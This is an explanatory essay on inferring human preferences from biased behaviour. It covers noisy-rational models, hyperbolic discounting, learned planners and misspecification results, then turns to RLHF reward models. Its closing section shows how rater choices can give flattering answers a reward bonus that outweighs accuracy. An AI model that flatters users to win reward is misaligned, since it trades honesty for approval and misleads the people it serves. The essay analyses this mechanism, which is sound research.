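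The planner needs a term for anchoring to recover the $25, and a researcher who adds one has already decided that the digits' influence is a bias. The same researcher would presumably not add a term for the "bias" of paying more for milk chocolate. *What are biases, anyway?* warns that the word covers many different kinds of thing, and that a given formalism may be unable to express some of them, so one extra term will not be enough. Armstrong had told his commenter much the same, saying he might agree with a proper account of bounded rationality that separated anchoring from taste, but only because its author would already have done the hard work.

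## The person who makes the same mistake every time

Clara sets out for lunch at a vegetarian café, but the shortest route passes a donut shop, and she goes in every time. Suppose the café really is worth 1 unit more to her than the donuts. Under the noisy-rational model with β = 1, she gives in with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, so a single lapse is unremarkable. But the model treats each lunch as independent, so the probability of ten lapses in ten lunches is 0.27¹⁰, or about 2 in a million.

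An observer would weigh this against the opposite hypothesis, that the donuts are worth 1 more to her.

| Lapses in a row | Probability if the café is worth 1 more | Probability if the donuts are worth 1 more | Odds in favour of the donuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.21 | 148 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.000002 | 0.044 | 22,026 to 1 |

Each lapse multiplies the odds that Clara prefers donuts by e. An observer who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 that she prefers the café would think donuts more likely after the seventh lapse, and after the tenth would put the odds at 22 to 1 in favor of donuts.

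Assuming more noise hardly helps, because random noise can explain an occasional lapse but not a habit. At β = 0 Clara chooses at random, and ten lapses have a probability of 1 in 1,024. If she prefers the café, no positive β makes them more likely, because she would give in less than half the time. A donut lover with a large β would go in almost every day, so a preference for donuts fits the ten lapses much better.

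Rohin Shah told Filan that, to keep the right answer, the model would have to assume that the person flips a coin every time they are in this situation, and that it comes up tails every time, so they take the bad action. Filan pointed out that the model would instead infer that the person prefers the bad action, and Shah agreed.

The evidence accumulates this fast because the model treats choices as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine someone with three routes to work who takes a slightly worse one four days running. If the rewards are known, the noisy-rational model predicts the best route on the fifth day as confidently as on the first. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that a person draws a whole policy, with a probability that rises exponentially with its expected reward, and then sticks to it. Four days on the worse route then make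 a fifth likely. In Overcooked, a game in which two players cook soup together, their model predicted real players' actions far more accurately than the noisy-rational model did.

They took the players' reward as known, and only hoped that the same model would improve inference about unknown rewards. For Clara, the model would slow the damage. If she picks one lunch habit for good, with the same probabilities as for a single lunch, ten lapses count as one draw and the odds stay at 2.7 to 1. Those odds still favour the donuts, because better habits remain more probable than worse ones.

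Steinhardt and Evans followed a similar inference day by day. Someone has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and finishes it on the last. The work takes the same effort on any day, and the reward for finishing shrinks slightly with each day of delay, so a fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. After six days of waiting, a method that allows only for random noise assigns a very high probability to the reward being worth less than the effort. When the person finally finishes, its estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, since the only remaining explanation is that they act almost at random. A method that also allows for hyperbolic discounting, a specific bias, never assigns a high probability to the reward being worth less than the effort.

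### How a plan changes at the shop door

A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + kt, where k sets how steeply they discount. With k = 1 per day, they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the discounted values are about $3.44 and $3.23. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100. Exponential discounting, the usual assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, multiplies a reward by the same factor for each step of delay, so it never produces such reversals.

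Suppose k = 1 for Clara, the donuts are worth 5 and are 3 steps from home, and lunch at the café is worth 9 and is 5 steps from home. At home, the donuts feel like 5/4 = 1.25 and the café like 9/6 = 1.5, so she sets out for the café. At the shop door, the donuts are 0 steps away and the café is 2, so the donuts feel like 5 and the café like 3, and she goes into the shop.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. A naive one expects to feel the same at the door as she does at home, so she takes the short route and gives in. A sophisticated one foresees the change and will take a detour that avoids the shop if it makes the walk to the café 6 steps long, because the café then feels worth 9/7 = 1.29, more than the donuts at 1.25. If the detour makes the walk 7 steps long, the café feels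 worth only 1.13, and she goes straight for the donuts.

If an observer allows that Clara may be naive, her lapse can be evidence that she values the café more than the donuts. If the donuts are worth 5 and k = 1, the café must be worth more than 7.5, or she would not have set out for it, and less than 15, or she would have walked past the shop. Under the noisy-rational model, the same lapse is evidence that she prefers the donuts.

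Evans and colleagues do not fix k or the type of discounter in advance. Each candidate explanation in their method specifies:

- how much the person values each restaurant, on arrival and one step later
- what they believe about which restaurants are open
- whether they discount at all and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated
- how steeply they discount
- how noisy their choices are

The method infers the person's wants, beliefs and biases together. It starts with a uniform prior over a fixed range for each, then multiplies the prior probability of each combination by the probability of the observed walk under that combination. Choices still follow the Boltzmann formula, but the formula now uses the person's discounted values and their beliefs about the world.

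If people can have false beliefs, their behaviour has more possible explanations. In one example, a walker takes the long way round to the café and passes a noodle shop that is closed. They may have been avoiding the donuts, or they may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. If they firmly believed it was open, the walk suggests that they like noodles a good deal, but if they knew it was closed, the walk is no evidence of how much they like noodles.

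The route can also distinguish a tempted walker from a donut lover. In the naive example, the donut shop has two branches, and the walker heads for the café but ends up at the farther branch. Someone who just wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer one. This assumes that the branches are equally good, since a walker who preferred the farther branch would take the same path.

In a third example, the same person goes to the donut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. Evans and colleagues' method gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café. If the model leaves out time inconsistency, it infers that they prefer the donuts and treats the café trip as noise. The 0.59 rises if the researcher assumes beforehand that very noisy choices are less likely. The inferred preference therefore depends partly on how much prior probability the researcher gives to noise and how much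 to temptation, which can't be determined from the observed trips.

### The comparison with human judges

The walkers were simulated figures on a grid, so no real person's preferences could confirm the answers. Evans and colleagues instead used people's judgments as the standard, assuming that people are good at inferring one another's preferences in simple, familiar settings.

Their first experiment split 120 participants into two groups. One saw the walk that ended at the donut shop, and the other saw the long detour to the café. Both groups had already watched the walker take efficient routes to the café twice, and knew that the walker had accurate information. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. The first group gave its highest ratings to giving in to temptation and the second to avoiding temptation, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk. But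 the earlier visits had suggested that the walker preferred the café, so the participants did not have to work out the preference and the bias from scratch.

The second experiment removed this help. Another 31 people explained a version of the first walk in their own words, and 40 explained a version of the second. The researchers sorted these explanations into categories that matched parts of their model. The three leading explanations for each walk were the same for people and the model, but false beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation. Temptation ranks lower in the model because it fits only a narrow range of values, such as 7.5 to 15 in Clara's case.

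In the third experiment, 50 people saw the two donut trips and the one café trip, and 54% said that the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compared this with their model's 59% and concluded that there is little support for the idea that people infer the most-chosen option to be the most valued. The result does count against the idea that everyone simply tallies choices, but the split was 27 to 23, and the reported margin of 7 percentage points includes an even split. Also, the 54% is the share of people who gave that answer, while the 59% is the model's confidence in it.

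### In defence of cake

When Shah used eating cake as his example of a bias, Filan also complained that such examples always treat eating cake as a mistake. He said people can care about living a long time and still eat some cake, and that "Sometimes cake's nice." Shah agreed, and said he only wanted to stop a machine from inferring too much from someone eating cake.

A richer model can also get this wrong. At the shop door, the donuts feel like 5 to Clara and the café like 3, so at β = 1 she goes in with probability 0.88, and the chance that she goes in ten times out of ten is about 28%. Someone who does not discount, and for whom donuts at that moment are worth 2 more than the café, has the same probabilities. The ten visits therefore don't favour either explanation, and the case for temptation rests on Clara setting out for the café. But people also change their plans for ordinary reasons.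 The smell of fresh donuts may make them more worth having. If the reward function covers only which restaurant she ends up in, a method may classify this as temptation, and a machine that relied on it would steer her away from a pleasure she was glad to come across.

Clara had planned otherwise, which is an obvious reason to call the visits mistakes. Evans and colleagues' model, however, measures her preferences by undiscounted value, which can conflict with her plan. Suppose lunch at the café were worth 7 instead of 9. At home it would feel like 7/6 = 1.17, less than the donuts at 1.25, so she would plan to eat donuts and then do so. The model would still rank the café higher, 7 against 5, although she chooses donuts both at home and at the door. Its standard is what Clara would choose if she didn't mind waiting at all, and she may not accept that standard.

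Peysakhovich (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, notes that a hyperbolic model leaves open which moment's preferences should count as the person's own. His alternative divides the person into a fast, automatic system 1 and a slower, deliberate system 2, each with its own rewards. For a dieter, a donut has a reward of 1 for system 1 and −1 for system 2, while a kale smoothie has a reward of 0 for system 1 and 1 for system 2. System 2 makes the choice, but overruling system 1 takes effort. If that effort subtracts 5 from system 2's reward, the kale smoothie is worth 1 − 5 = −4 and the donut is worth −1, so the dieter eats the donut.

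Peysakhovich says that this gives a consistent test of whether an intervention helps, provided that system 2's rewards are the person's true ones. In this single choice, a person with just one set of rewards, who values the donut 3 more than the kale, would also choose the donut. By system 2's rewards, though, the donut is worth 2 less than the kale. The choice fits both accounts, so treating system 2 as the true self is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

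Peysakhovich also tested what happens when a method assumes the wrong kind of person. In a grid with a donut and a kale smoothie, simulated dieters who started close to the donut ate it, so a method that assumed rationality inferred that they liked donuts. Methods that assumed the correct two-system model inferred that only system 1 liked them. That model had two versions, which differed in whether system 1 anticipates system 2's later choices. When system 1 did anticipate them, a method that assumed it didn't was misled in the same way as the method that assumed rationality. The opposite error did little harm.

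Longer patterns of behaviour are better evidence of a conflict. A person with stable rewards and exponential discounting has no reason to pay to remove an option, since they can just decline it. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, reports field experiments in two home grocery delivery programmes. What people chose in advance often differed from what they chose on the spot, and about half accepted an offer to commit to their advance choices. Those whose choices were more inconsistent were less likely to accept, perhaps because they were less aware of the problem. So a machine that relied on people to commit themselves would tend to miss those with the most inconsistent choices. And although accepting the offer shows that a person wants to be held to the earlier choice, it does not prove that the earlier choice reflects what they really want. Sadoff and colleagues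 evaluated welfare by separate measures based on advance choices, immediate choices and choices that were unambiguous.

Economists have argued over the same step. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises the practice of treating departures from rational choice as mistakes and then reconstructing what the person would have chosen had they reasoned correctly. It argues that this practice implicitly assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, can make sense of correcting preferences without any inner agent. This seems a better description of what is wrong with Clara's lunches, since her plan and her visit to the shop clearly do not fit. But the mismatch does not show that she should give up the visit,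 since she could also restore the fit by dropping the plan.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (Perry, 2018), Shah offers another standard, using the example of a graduate student who procrastinates and misses a deadline. A machine that assumed perfect choices might infer that graduate students like missing deadlines. It could recognise the mistake if it had the information that students procrastinate for reasons they would not endorse on reflection. This is a sensible basis for calling the missed deadline a mistake, and it applies to Clara's donuts too if she regrets them. But a record of her lunches doesn't include her reflections, and giving those reflections more weight than her lunches is again a normative assumption.

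Evans and colleagues' model is more accurate about people like Clara than the noisy-rational model, but it still has to assume which behavior reflects what a person wants. The noisy-rational model assumes that whatever a person reliably does is what they want. The richer model assumes that steep discounting and false beliefs are errors, and that everything else it can represent, apart from noise, is preference. Armstrong's *Three anchorings* illustrates how hard it is to decide what counts as an error. In it, three similar details change what someone pays for chocolate, and Armstrong regards the first as clearly a bias, the second as debatable and the third as clearly a preference.

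### When the discounting is known

Work since Evans and colleagues' 2015 results has made the difficulty more precise. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how much a person's behaviour reveals about their preferences when the observer already knows exactly how that person discounts. In their example, buying a gym membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and the later benefits 30, while going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A naive discounter therefore buys the membership and then goes home, while a sophisticated one never buys it.

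Quite different wants produce the same behaviour in the naive case. Suppose another person enjoys having a membership card, worth 1, finds exercise mildly unpleasant, at −1, and gets nothing from it afterwards. Buying is again worth 1 at the outset and exercising is again worth −1 at the gym, so with the same discounting and the same β, the two people make every choice with the same probability. Without discounting, the first person should exercise, for a total of 13, while the second should keep the card and go home, for a total of 1. Even a machine that had exact information about how both people discounted could not tell from their choices which one to encourage to exercise.

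Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is normal. In nearly every environment of limited length, any reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour under the person's own discounting but leads to different recommendations under exponential discounting. The exception is when the two kinds of discounting agree over the first step, which would defeat the purpose of correcting the bias. Evans and colleagues narrow the ambiguity by inferring values only for the restaurants, which excludes rewards such as the pleasure of carrying a card. Someone has to choose that restriction, though it may be reasonable for lunch.

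The shortage of evidence is worse when the discount rate and the beliefs are also unknown. With three situations and two actions in each, a policy provides 3 independent numbers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counts 22 in the discount rate, rewards and beliefs together, so researchers commonly assume that a few parameters determine all 22.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone whose mistakes fade with practice. They assume either that the learner's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero or that the learner's behaviour settles into the noisy-rational pattern. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring what the learner wants and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Early mistakes need not mislead such an observer, but Clara's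 case is still a problem because, if she is still eating donuts after years of practice, both assumptions imply that she wants donuts.

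## Simulated people whose biases are known

Nobody can look up whether the real Clara values the café more than the donuts. But a programmer who simulates Clara writes both her reward function and her bias, and can therefore run an inference method on her simulated lunches and compare its answer with the truth. The main experiments of this kind date from 2019 to 2022 and measure how much assuming the wrong planner harms inference. Mathematical work from 2022 to 2024 adds exact conditions under which a wrong assumption does no harm.

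### Learning the planner instead of assuming it

Evans and colleagues' method can only account for biases that its designers thought of, and correcting for the wrong bias can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who allows two weeks for writing a paper and misses the deadline because the writing takes longer. A machine that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues instead tried to have a machine learn the planner from data.

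Their simulated people walked around random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a positive or negative reward. Any step could go wrong and take the walker sideways. Five kinds of walker had a bias:

- naive hyperbolic discounters, who give in to temptation
- sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, who go out of their way to avoid it
- myopic walkers, who plan only a few steps ahead and never notice distant rewards
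- overconfident walkers, who underestimate the chance of slipping and pass close to penalties
- underconfident walkers, who overestimate that chance and go a long way round

A sixth walker planned perfectly. Each of the six also had a noisy version, which applied the Boltzmann formula to the same values, so there were twelve walkers in all.

The learned planner was a value iteration network, a neural network modelled on a standard planning calculation. That calculation, value iteration, gives each square a value based on its own reward and the values of the squares within reach, and repeats this until the values settle. The network performs ten rounds of a similar calculation, with adjustable weights that determine how value spreads from square to square. The researchers can hold the rewards fixed and train the weights until the output matches the walker's behaviour, which amounts to learning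 the planner, or they can hold the weights fixed and train the rewards instead.

Adjusting the planner and rewards together runs into the no-free-lunch result. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar grids, but this still allows a planner that minimises reward, paired with reversed rewards. They therefore tried two further assumptions separately. The first was that people plan nearly perfectly. The network learned to imitate 7,000 simulated perfect walkers, and training then adjusted the planner and rewards together to fit a biased walker's behaviour in 8,000 grids. The second was that somebody already knows some of the rewards. The network received the true rewards for 7,000 of the biased walker's 8,000 grids, learned the planner from those, and inferred the rewards in the remaining 1,000.

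Shah and colleagues scored each method by letting a perfect planner act on the inferred rewards and measuring what share of the maximum true reward it earned. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate only perfect walkers or only noisy-rational ones, then kept the network fixed while inferring rewards.

| Method | Walkers without noise | Noisy walkers | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
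| Assume perfect choices | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learn the planner, starting from near-perfect planning | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learn the planner with neither assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The network with neither assumption recovered almost nothing of what the walkers wanted, but it was the best at predicting what they did. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards and compared each method's predictions with the walker's actions. For the perfect walker, this network was right 72% of the time, and the version that started from near-perfect planning was right 64% of the time. An exact planning algorithm was right only 26% of the time, even though its inferred rewards earned 98% of the maximum. High accuracy is hard to reach in this test because several moves are often equally good.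 The results fit Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, which implies that a method can predict behavior well without finding the right wants.

Learning the planner beat assuming noisy rationality by 7 points on average without known rewards and by 10 points with them. But without known rewards, little of the gain seems to have come from detecting biases. The version that started from near-perfect planning gained 12 points on walkers without noise and 15 on the perfect walker, who has no bias to detect, but only 1 point on noisy walkers. For the noisy naive discounter, who is most like Clara, it scored 76%, against 77% for assumed noisy rationality, a difference within the margins of error. The machine could correct for this walker's temptation only after it was told what the walker wanted in 7,000 other grids, which raised the score to 98.5%.

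The network was also a poor planner. For the perfect walker, the exact algorithm scored 98%, while the network trained on known rewards scored 87% and the one that started from near-perfect planning scored 88.5%. The exact algorithm wrongly assumed that the biased walkers made perfect choices, but it still averaged 95% on those without noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that a method can do well here just by finding the square where the walker ends up, since a planner can then go there and stay. A wrong theory of mistakes therefore lowers the score only slightly on their grids, as long as the walker reaches the best square in the end. However, the exact algorithm's score fell to 9% for the walker whose only fault was random slips.

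Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from the network outweighed the gain from learning the bias, and expected better learned planners to change this. That comparison depends on the networks available in 2019, but the 3% figure does not, because even a better network would need an assumption to distinguish a person's wants from their errors.

### When observation makes the estimate worse

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, avoided the network's inaccuracy by calculating exactly how an observer should update on what a simulated person does. They created eight kinds of imperfect planner by altering the Bellman equation, the rule behind value iteration:

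V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′))

The value of a situation is the reward r from the best action plus γ times the value of the next situation, averaged over the situations s′ that might follow. Replacing the maximum over actions with a Boltzmann-weighted average gives a noisy-rational person. Changing the probabilities P gives an optimist, or someone who overestimates their control over chance. Changing r gives someone who minds losses more than they enjoy gains, and lowering γ gives someone short-sighted.

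They tested the planners in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions, and showed the observer up to 30 steps of behaviour. They scored the observer by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the final probability it gave to the true reward function. An observer who ignores the behaviour gives each candidate a probability of 1/64, for a log loss of 4.16.

When the observer assumed noisy rationality and the simulated person had a different bias, the log loss rose so much that the observer could do better by ignoring the behaviour. Clara's ten lapses had the same effect, because the observer was at first rightly confident that she preferred the café but ended up thinking she more likely preferred donuts. In Chan and colleagues' example, a short-sighted walker heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to enter the plan. An observer who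 assumes noisy rationality would infer that the nearby reward cannot be much smaller than the distant one.

A rough model of the right bias did much better. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong severity still beat one who assumed noisy rationality. It even helped to treat a person who looks a fixed number of steps ahead as someone who discounts steeply, or the reverse. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to add biases to a model one at a time, but each simulated person had only one bias, and real people have many.

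A bias can make behaviour more informative if the observer models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, the driver has to merge into a lane of traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars whatever the reward function is, so the observer learns nothing, and the typical probability it assigns to the true reward function stays at 25%. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges between the cars, unless they care a great deal about speed, in which case they swerve off the road to overtake. For this driver, the typical probability rises to 50%, provided the observer knows how far ahead the driver plans.

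### How close the model has to be

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the planner leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small error in the planner can lead to an enormous error in the reward, and gave conditions under which the reward error stays in proportion to the planner error.

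In a concrete version of their bad case, a person picks a point between 0 and 1, and an unknown number θ describes which end they like, with θ near 0 for the bottom and near 1 for the top. If the person picks 0.9, the noisy-rational model implies that they like the top end. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001 are about a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a point in a band one trillionth wide around 0.9. The band is so thin that they still land in it less than once in a thousand picks, so the model describes everyone's behaviour almost perfectly. Yet a pick inside the band is overwhelming evidence that θ is near 0, while the model implies nearly the opposite.

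Hong and colleagues showed that when actions vary continuously, any set of observations has a possible quirk like this that makes the squared error in the inferred reward more than half the largest possible. They think such a quirk is unlikely in practice, which seems right, because it would have to occur exactly where the observer happened to look.

Their positive theorem needs two conditions. A single reward function must fit the data best, and the policies must be strongly log-concave. This means that if one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Under these conditions,

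expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the true and assumed policies

The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of the person's action to its probability under the model, and it is zero when the two agree. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. This guaranteed limit shrinks as the researcher improves the model.

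Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates log-concavity, though the condition sounds mild. They compare it to the fact that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. A greater limitation is that the theorem is little help when the model is far from right. With the café worth 9 and the donuts worth 5, the noisy-rational model at β = 1 gives Clara a 2% chance of entering the donut shop, but she enters 88% of the time. The divergence at the shop door is about 3.2. An observer using this model would conclude that the donuts are worth 2 more than the café, when the café is worth 4 more.

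Hong and colleagues gradually varied the size of a bias in simulated people. These people underestimated the chance of slipping while moving on a grid, discounted future rewards too steeply, misjudged the engine of a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander, or had not finished learning to fly it. In each case, small divergences from the assumed model of human behavior came with small errors in the inferred reward.

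Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players made a systematic mistake: they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then moved the assumed planner step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The error in the inferred reward fell along the way, and there was no sign that a small modelling error caused a large error in the reward. But the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, and having one number to infer leaves hardly any room for the alternative explanations that make the general problem hard.

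### Which errors the noisy-rational model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which planners an observer can safely model as noisily rational, regardless of what the person wants or how much data the observer has. They used a lower standard of success, which requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and a higher standard, which requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

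By the higher standard, the only error the model can have is a wrong value of β, which changes only the units of the inferred values. The true β may depend on what the person wants, but it has to be the same in every situation. If Ben chooses less carefully on evenings when he is tired and the observer misses this, the observer will rank a day with cake and a book above a day with fruit and a film, although Ben prefers the fruit and the film.

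By the lower standard, the model tolerates every planner that gives each action some probability and takes the best action most often in each situation. The observer still finds that Ben's best day combines cake with a film. Because the errors can otherwise follow any pattern, the model is safer than its assumption of random slips suggests. Assuming perfect choices is much riskier, because that model tolerates no error by either standard.

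The converse of the theorem also holds. If a planner's most frequent action in some situation is not the best one, the model can give the wrong answer about which policy is best. This applies to the Ben who has resolved to eat fruit but takes cake four days out of five, and to Clara at the shop door.

| What the observer gets wrong | Is the best policy guaranteed? | Is the full ranking guaranteed? |
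|---|---|---|
| The value of β, which is the same in all situations | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of errors, when the best action is still the most frequent | Yes | No |
| The pattern of errors, when a worse action is the most frequent | No | No |
| The person's discount rate | No | No |
| The person's beliefs about what actions lead to | No | No |

For the last two rows, Skalse and Abate had shown only that exact recovery fails. They presumed that a nearly right discount rate would give nearly right policies, but left the question open. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this is not true in general. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the observer's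 discount rate is even slightly wrong, no bound below 0.5 is guaranteed on the distance between the inferred and true reward functions.

A near-tie between large amounts shows how this happens. Suppose a holiday next year is worth 1,000 to Ben, he values next year at 0.9 of this year, and working overtime now to pay for it has a disutility of 901. The deal is worth 900 − 901 = −1 to him, so at β = 1 he accepts such offers 27% of the time. An observer who knows what the holiday is worth but assumes a rate of 0.89 will infer a disutility of only 891, because 890 − 891 is also −1. A machine that later uses this estimate to plan for Ben at his true rate will value the deal at 900 − 891 = 9 and sign him up for the overtime. With larger amounts, a smaller error in the rate causes the same reversal, so no error is small enough to be safe for every reward function.

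If the machine had kept the wrong rate, it would have valued the deal at −1 and correctly turned it down, so the loss comes from correcting the rate without repeating the inference. Ben loses only 1 by taking the deal, which is small compared with the amounts involved. The theorem is therefore most worrying for someone who wants a guarantee for every conceivable reward function, and less worrying for someone who can put a limit on how much is at stake.

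The same holds for beliefs about what actions lead to. If Anna takes the bus because she wrongly thinks it is faster, an observer who assumes she knows the travel times will infer that she does not mind arriving late. Skalse and Abate proved that even a slight mismatch between the person's beliefs and those the observer assumes removes any guarantee below 0.5.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can in principle do even more harm. At β = 1, Ben takes cake 50.025% of the time if he prefers it by 0.001, and 49.975% of the time if he prefers fruit by 0.001. Misjudging his frequencies by a twentieth of a percentage point therefore reverses the answer, though the mistake matters little to Ben because his preference is so weak. In a longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that their proof establishes a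 problem only for rewards very close to zero. They consider such rewards unlikely and suggest excluding them.

These results seem to contradict Hong and colleagues, who derived a finite limit on the harm from a wrong discount rate, but the two teams consider different sets of reward functions and measure error differently. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. Hong and colleagues also measure error by the squared distance between reward parameters, which makes a weak preference for cake very close to a weak preference for fruit. Skalse and Abate consider all reward functions and treat those two preferences as opposites.

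Hong and colleagues' setting is more realistic for a task with a few known features, such as landing a spacecraft, but I think Skalse and Abate's is more realistic for working out what somebody wants from life, because nobody has a short list of features that is sure to contain the answer. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but only if the true reward function is still included, which we can't tell from the observed behaviour.

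### Errors that fade with practice

All of these studies specify the person's pattern of errors before the inference begins. A more recent alternative is to assume a rate at which the errors shrink. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of someone still finding out which films they like while a recommendation system tries to infer their taste.

In the less demanding of the two models, the person's total shortfall over T choices is at most f(T), which grows more slowly than T. If f(T) is the square root of T, the total is at most 10 after 100 choices and 100 after 10,000, so the limit on the average shortfall per choice falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The person may err in any pattern and may repeat a mistake many times, provided mistakes eventually become rare enough.

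This assumption is enough for finding good options. An observer can guess that the person's latest choice is the best one, and with rewards between 0 and 1, those guesses fall short by at most 1 + f(T) in total. But the observer can't learn from the assumption how much the person values anything else. Someone who takes cake every day has no shortfall, whether cake is the only dessert they enjoy or they enjoy every dessert equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any method's error about the strength of preferences grows in proportion to the number of choices.

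Their other model recovers those strengths by using the Boltzmann formula again. The person applies it to their current estimates of what each option is worth, and these estimates approach the true values at a known rate. β stays fixed, so the person keeps making random mistakes even as their estimates improve.

The observer then works backwards from the overall frequencies. Suppose Ben takes cake at half of his first ten lunches in the canteen and at 80% of the rest. After 100 lunches, the overall share is 77% and the inferred difference between cake and fruit is 1.21. After 1,000 lunches, the inferred difference is 1.37, close to the true 1.39. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the effect of early mistakes fades in this way with high probability, as long as the person has tried every option. They conjecture, but do not prove, that some method can also match the person's choice probabilities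 equally well.

When people err out of ignorance, an assumption about how fast they learn is easier to accept than a fixed error rate. But in both models, the person finds out the true reward of every choice soon after making it. Ben learns at once whether the cake is dry, but if cake harms his health, he may not find out for 30 years, and until then he has no reason to choose better.

### Who decides which reward is the true one

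Chan and colleagues considered testing real people but did not, because experimenters cannot choose which biases a person has and have no independent access to what the person wants. Experimenters could ask people to state their rewards, but interpreting the answers would require assumptions about the biases that affect those answers. If those assumptions were wrong, Chan and colleagues wrote, "we would remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences."

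Hong and colleagues' pilots are a partial exception, because the researchers had set the task and so knew that the goal was to land on the pad. Researchers can't learn in this way that someone wants cake or a long life, because they don't assign those desires.

In a simulation, the programmer decides what counts as a bias by writing one reward function into the code and labelling the rest of the program a bias. Chan and colleagues simulate a loss-averse person who converts a gain of r into ln(1 + r) and a loss of r into −c · ln(1 + r), and then plans perfectly using the converted rewards. With c = 2, this person refuses a coin toss that wins 20 or loses 10, because its average value is about −0.88 by the converted rewards, although it is 5 by the original ones. The refusal is a mistake only if the original rewards are labelled the true ones.

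Chan and colleagues remark that this person is equivalent to a perfect planner whose rewards are the converted ones. An observer can't tell from the simulated behaviour whether the person overreacts to losses or losses really matter more to them. The refusal counts as a mistake in their experiment because they score the observer against the original rewards. If they had used the converted rewards, the refusal would have been correct, and an observer who adjusted for loss aversion would have been wrong.

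## Comparisons used to train language models

Developers of language models apply the noisy-rational model to real people, whose true rewards no programmer has written down. They show a rater a question and two candidate answers, and the rater picks the one that seems better. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

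To turn choices into scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents, each item has a positive strength, and a judge prefers item i to item j with a probability equal to i's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives

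P(i over j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats both formulas as one model. In training, developers fit the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. They therefore infer what raters want just as an observer would infer Ben's taste in desserts. The answer that raters choose more often gets the higher score, and each choice of the other answer counts as a slip.

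### A bonus for flattery

Suppose two answers are equally accurate and useful, but one is longer or flatters the person who asked. If raters pick that one 65% of the time, the formula assigns it a reward ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62 higher than the other's at β = 1. As with Ben's desserts, a different fixed β would only change the units.

The bonus for flattery can outweigh a real difference in quality. If 62% of raters would choose the more accurate of two answers without flattery, that answer's reward is 0.49 higher. Adding flattery to the less accurate answer then puts its reward 0.13 ahead.

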